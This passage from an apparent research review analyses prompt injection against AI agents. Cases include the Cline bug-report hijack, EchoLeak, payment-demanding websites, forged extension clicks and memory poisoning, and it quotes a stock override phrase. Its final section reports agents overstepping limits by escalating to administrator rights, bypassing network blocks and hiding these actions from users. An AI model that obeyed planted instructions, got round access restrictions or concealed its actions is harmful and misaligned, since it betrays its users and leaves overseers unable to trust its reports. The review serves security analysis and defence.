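The evidence that more capable models resist attacks better is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates from their public competition with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science. The correlation was −0.31, which would mean that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, attacks worked less often on larger models, succeeding 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its raw capability.

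Greater capability can make an agent more dangerous once it follows a planted instruction. Of the eight models the Tsinghua researchers tested, the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, was hijacked in only 3.0% of the runs where it encountered a planted instruction, compared with 12.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The small model also completed far fewer of its users' tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attack. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, planted instructions worked slightly more often on Sol, the largest version, than on Luna, the smallest.

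The best evidence that capability helps comes from a related problem. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in environments designed to steer them away from the user's best purchase. With little reasoning, Luna never made the best purchase and Sol made it 51.7% of the time. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90.0%. But that task mostly requires comparing products carefully, while an agent facing a planted instruction has to keep track of who is entitled to give it orders. More reasoning has sometimes made agents easier to hijack, as Jia and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

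Current models remain vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 19 models and found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so most of the unsuccessful attacks failed for reasons other than explicit refusal.

Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more training against injection, so it is difficult to separate the two effects by comparing generations. Training the same model further gives a cleaner comparison. Qwen3.8-27B was already fairly resistant when Dhouib and colleagues began, with an attack success rate of 5.8% on AgentDojo. Their method reduced it to 0.9% while leaving the model's general abilities about the same, so fixing at least some of the remaining susceptibility didn't require a more capable model.

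## What attacks on deployed agents show

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents worked in simulated offices, and researchers wrote the planted text or invited others to write it. With deployed agents, people plant instructions for their own reasons, and the public learns only what a vendor or researcher chooses to publish about what the agent did.

### Planted instructions on the open web

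In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or news stories about injection, so two reviewers sorted them, often handling near-identical cases as a group. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

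The people who ran the sites wrote about 81% of these instructions. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and under 2% were in visitors' comments and similar contributions. So the author is usually the page's owner, whereas in many laboratory tests an intruder plants the instructions in somebody else's document.

The researchers added more cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They then sorted the instructions by apparent aim. Some have more than one, so the counts for each aim add up to more than the total.

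| Apparent aim | What a typical instruction asks for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | Random numbers or endless text | 8,894 |
| Protecting data | No reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots | A particular word in the reply, if the reader is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | Some other task in place of the current one | 2,632 |
| Improving a reputation | Praise for a product, or treating the page as the authority | 1,521 |
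| Stealing data | The system prompt or a secret | 13 |

A model that obeys any of these instructions departs from what its user asked for. But a person who asks AI systems not to copy their biography is hardly misusing them. Even the disruptive instructions may come from owners who just want scrapers to go away. So the people who plant instructions are not always malicious, although the one in the travel-note case clearly was.

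About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors, and 99% openly told the model to replace its task. The 99% figure partly reflects the search method, because searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds attacks that use them, not attacks such as a payment document with one altered line. The study therefore measures how common crude attacks are but provides little evidence about disguised or undetectable ones.

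Google reported a similar scan in April 2026, with similar limits. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI systems stay away. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the researchers gave no absolute numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey existing planted instructions. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these instructions, presenting each page in four formats. The models complied in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, a format that removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Each run was a single summary by a model without tools, so the results don't show what a full agent would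 have done next.

The models pointed out an injection in 838 runs, about 16%, so the low rate doesn't mean that they usually recognized the instructions. In another 13% they failed to produce a usable answer, often because the page was too long. In most of the rest, the model wrote its summary without mentioning the instruction, so we can't tell whether it rejected the instruction or passed over it. Some formats also strip out the parts of a page where site owners tend to hide instructions, so the model may never have received the text.

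In six runs, a model explicitly identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. That is under 1% of the runs in which a model pointed out an injection, much lower than the 634 turns from Qwen3-8B would suggest. These six are the clearest examples of a model recognizing malicious text from the real web and still complying with it. They are also fairly mild, because the model at least warns its user about the page before following the instruction.

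### Websites that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a fake documentation site for a software library. The site's makers filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. Hidden text contained an error message and directions for the agent to fix the error by buying a $3 developer license, by card or in cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw the same payment options.

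No one has shown that a real user's agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects the wallet was used in earlier scams. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless records financial losses and classes the harm as realized. Incident counts based on that monitor would therefore include a theft that Zscaler didn't report.

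Zscaler did show that some models would pay. It built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. Four of 26 models made the payment, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. Real software often requires a paid license, so an agent that received only the text might have had trouble telling the scam from an honest vendor. An agent that could see that the instructions were hidden off-screen would have had much better evidence. The runs could therefore belong under "missed" or "undetectable". Zscaler published no reasoning from them, so we can't exclude "recognized" either.

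A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling models to treat it as the official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they could trust. None accepted the fake when the material included the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. This is a good example of a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, because supplying a missing fact corrected the error. But the other 25 models in each setup avoided the error without that fact, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

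### The email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organization's mail and files to answer employees' questions. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending one email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack required no particular action from the user, and Microsoft finished its patch in May.

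In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) recognized a pattern from a dozen earlier products. Planted text gets the system to fetch private data and put it in the address of a link, which carries the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft had defenses against this, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack email got past both its injection classifier and its link filter. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that, according to Microsoft, no attacker obtained customers' data this way.

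A stranger's email had no authority over Copilot, and an honest email would have no reason to ask for private data to be sent outside the company. The attack is therefore hard to call "undetectable", at least if Copilot's model could see that the text came from an outside email. We can't tell whether the model "missed" the attack or "recognized" it without seeing its reasoning, which isn't public. The classifier's failure doesn't settle this, because the classifier was a separate filter and could have missed an attack that the model recognized.

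In a one-sentence official description of the flaw, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft said that "AI command injection" let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

### The bot that read bug reports

Cline is an open-source programming assistant with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a bot, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot could run commands on its host machine.

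Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that an attacker could take control of the bot through the title of a report. The title described a technical problem and included an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. Khan tested this on a copy of the project, and the bot installed the program every time. From there, an attacker could reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

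Opus 4.5 had been the hardest model to hijack in Gray Swan's competition. One likely reason it did so badly here is that Cline's software pasted the title directly into the bot's prompt. This put the stranger's words among the maintainers' instructions, without the tool-output marker that developers train models to rely on. The bot still had some evidence of where the words came from, because the prompt labeled them as the title of a report.

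"Missed" is probably the best grade for Khan's test. The bot couldn't inspect the program before running it, and the address made it look like part of Cline's own project, but the bot shouldn't take installation orders from a bug report's title. The log Khan published contains the bot's command and a short description of it but no reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether the bot noticed that a stranger was giving it orders.

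A real attack followed Khan's tests. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public archives to recover a deleted bug report from January 28 whose title closely resembled Khan's tests. On February 17, an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Bargury is confident that the attacker got in through the bot. Khan considers that the most obvious route but not a certain one.

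Even the attacker's part may not count as misuse, which in DeepMind's scheme requires someone who intends harm. Installing software on thousands of computers without permission is harmful whatever the motive, but the software, OpenClaw, is a legitimate program, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

Khan had reported the flaw on January 1 and got no useful reply. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) admits this and says the company removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on February 9. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong credential and left the stolen one active. The postmortem is candid about Cline's errors. It says that a crafted title could "trick" Claude, but gives no evidence about how the bot interpreted the title.

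### Forged clicks and false memories

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that a user can start with a click (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The security firm Manifold found that another browser extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately.

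Here the attacker doesn't need to write any instructions, because Anthropic supplied the task. The only deception is about who started it. The assistant's software never checked whether the click was real, so the model presumably received the same request it would have received from a real click. Of all these cases, this is the strongest candidate for an attack the model couldn't have detected. The fault lies with the surrounding software, which could have checked the click.

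Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw in May by limiting outside callers to the fixed list of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that this restricted what callers could request but not who could make requests. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the gap was still unpatched in the current version as of July 14.

Researchers published another attack that month, on agents that keep notes between sessions. CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent’s memory* (2026) explains how one email gets the agent to save a false fact about the user, conceal the change and rely on the fact later. Forkast reports that the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

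A single attack of this kind can involve two grades. When the agent reads the email, it can see that an outsider wrote it, so saving the "fact" is at best a missed instruction. A week later, the agent finds the same claim among its own notes. Unless the notes record where each entry came from, it may be unable to tell the false entry from the rest. An investigator who examined only the later session would conclude that the agent behaved reasonably.

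### What incident records leave out

The public records of these cases describe software well. The official advisory on Cline's unauthorized release, as reproduced by Miggo, covers the altered package, the stolen credential and the corrected version, but its description of the incident doesn't mention the bot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* mentions the bot and lists who developed and deployed the systems involved and whom they harmed. It doesn't indicate whether the bot took the title for a maintainer's instruction.

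Vendors have little practical reason to find out whether an agent recognized an intrusion, because they need to make the same fixes either way. Cline needed to remove the bot and replace its credentials, and Microsoft needed to close the leak. Publishing the agent's full context could also expose private data or give other attackers a working example.

Most real cases can't be graded from the published record. At best, we can rule out a grade by working out what the agent must have received. To go further, an investigator would need the exact text the agent received, with its role markers, and any reasoning it wrote before acting. A vendor that had kept the full context could also rerun the agent from the same point many times, as Jia and colleagues did, and measure how often it recognized the instruction. Only the model's developer could examine the internal states of closed models like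 those behind Copilot and Cline's bot.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody has planted instructions. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a dead link or a denied permission. The agents included OpenAI's Codex and, in a small pilot, Anthropic's Claude Code. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent planned or did something the researchers rated a medium or severe risk, such as getting around an access restriction or contacting a stranger.

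In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file containing a secret. It searched the machine, found that it could act as an administrator, and used that access to print the system's stored settings. These included the secret, which it gave to the user, and the researchers' key for OpenAI's services. In another run, a website kept blocking an agent for making too many requests. The agent found the site owner's email address in their résumé and wrote to ask for the data.

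The errors do seem to have triggered this. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same method flagged only three actions, none of them severe. The exact rate is less certain, because a language model did the grading and a second model agreed that there was a problem in only 82% of a sample of flagged runs. Some users had also asked for a protected file on a machine that let the agent take administrator rights without a password, and had arguably authorized it to do so.

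These cases involve no malicious human, so they are mistakes or misalignment rather than misuse. Jha and colleagues think developers have optimized agents to complete tasks without teaching them when to stop. On the broad reading of "knowingly", harm from that tendency is misalignment. The narrow reading is sometimes easier to apply here than in a hijacking, because the limit can appear explicitly in an error message. In the Claude Code pilot, an agent worked out that the network was blocking a site, and stopped. A setting meant to keep it pursuing its goal then restarted it, and it bypassed the block. It also saved instructions for doing so in its memory without telling the user. Agents failed to report 41% of the risky actions they completed.

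These agents were still working on the user's task, whereas a hijacked agent usually serves a stranger's purpose, but the two cases are more similar than they look. The title used to take over Cline's bot and the page with the $3 request were both written to look like the solution to an error. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which forged error messages were effective injections. An attacker who forges one may be exploiting a persistence that the model already has and that also makes agents dangerous after a real error.

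This gives the broad reading some support in such cases, though nobody has tested this directly in Cline's bot. A test could give the bot a real error whose remedy is to install an unfamiliar program, then compare the result with the forged version. If the bot installed the program equally often, the attack would depend less on confusion about who was speaking and more on the bot's habit of doing whatever seems to let it continue the task.
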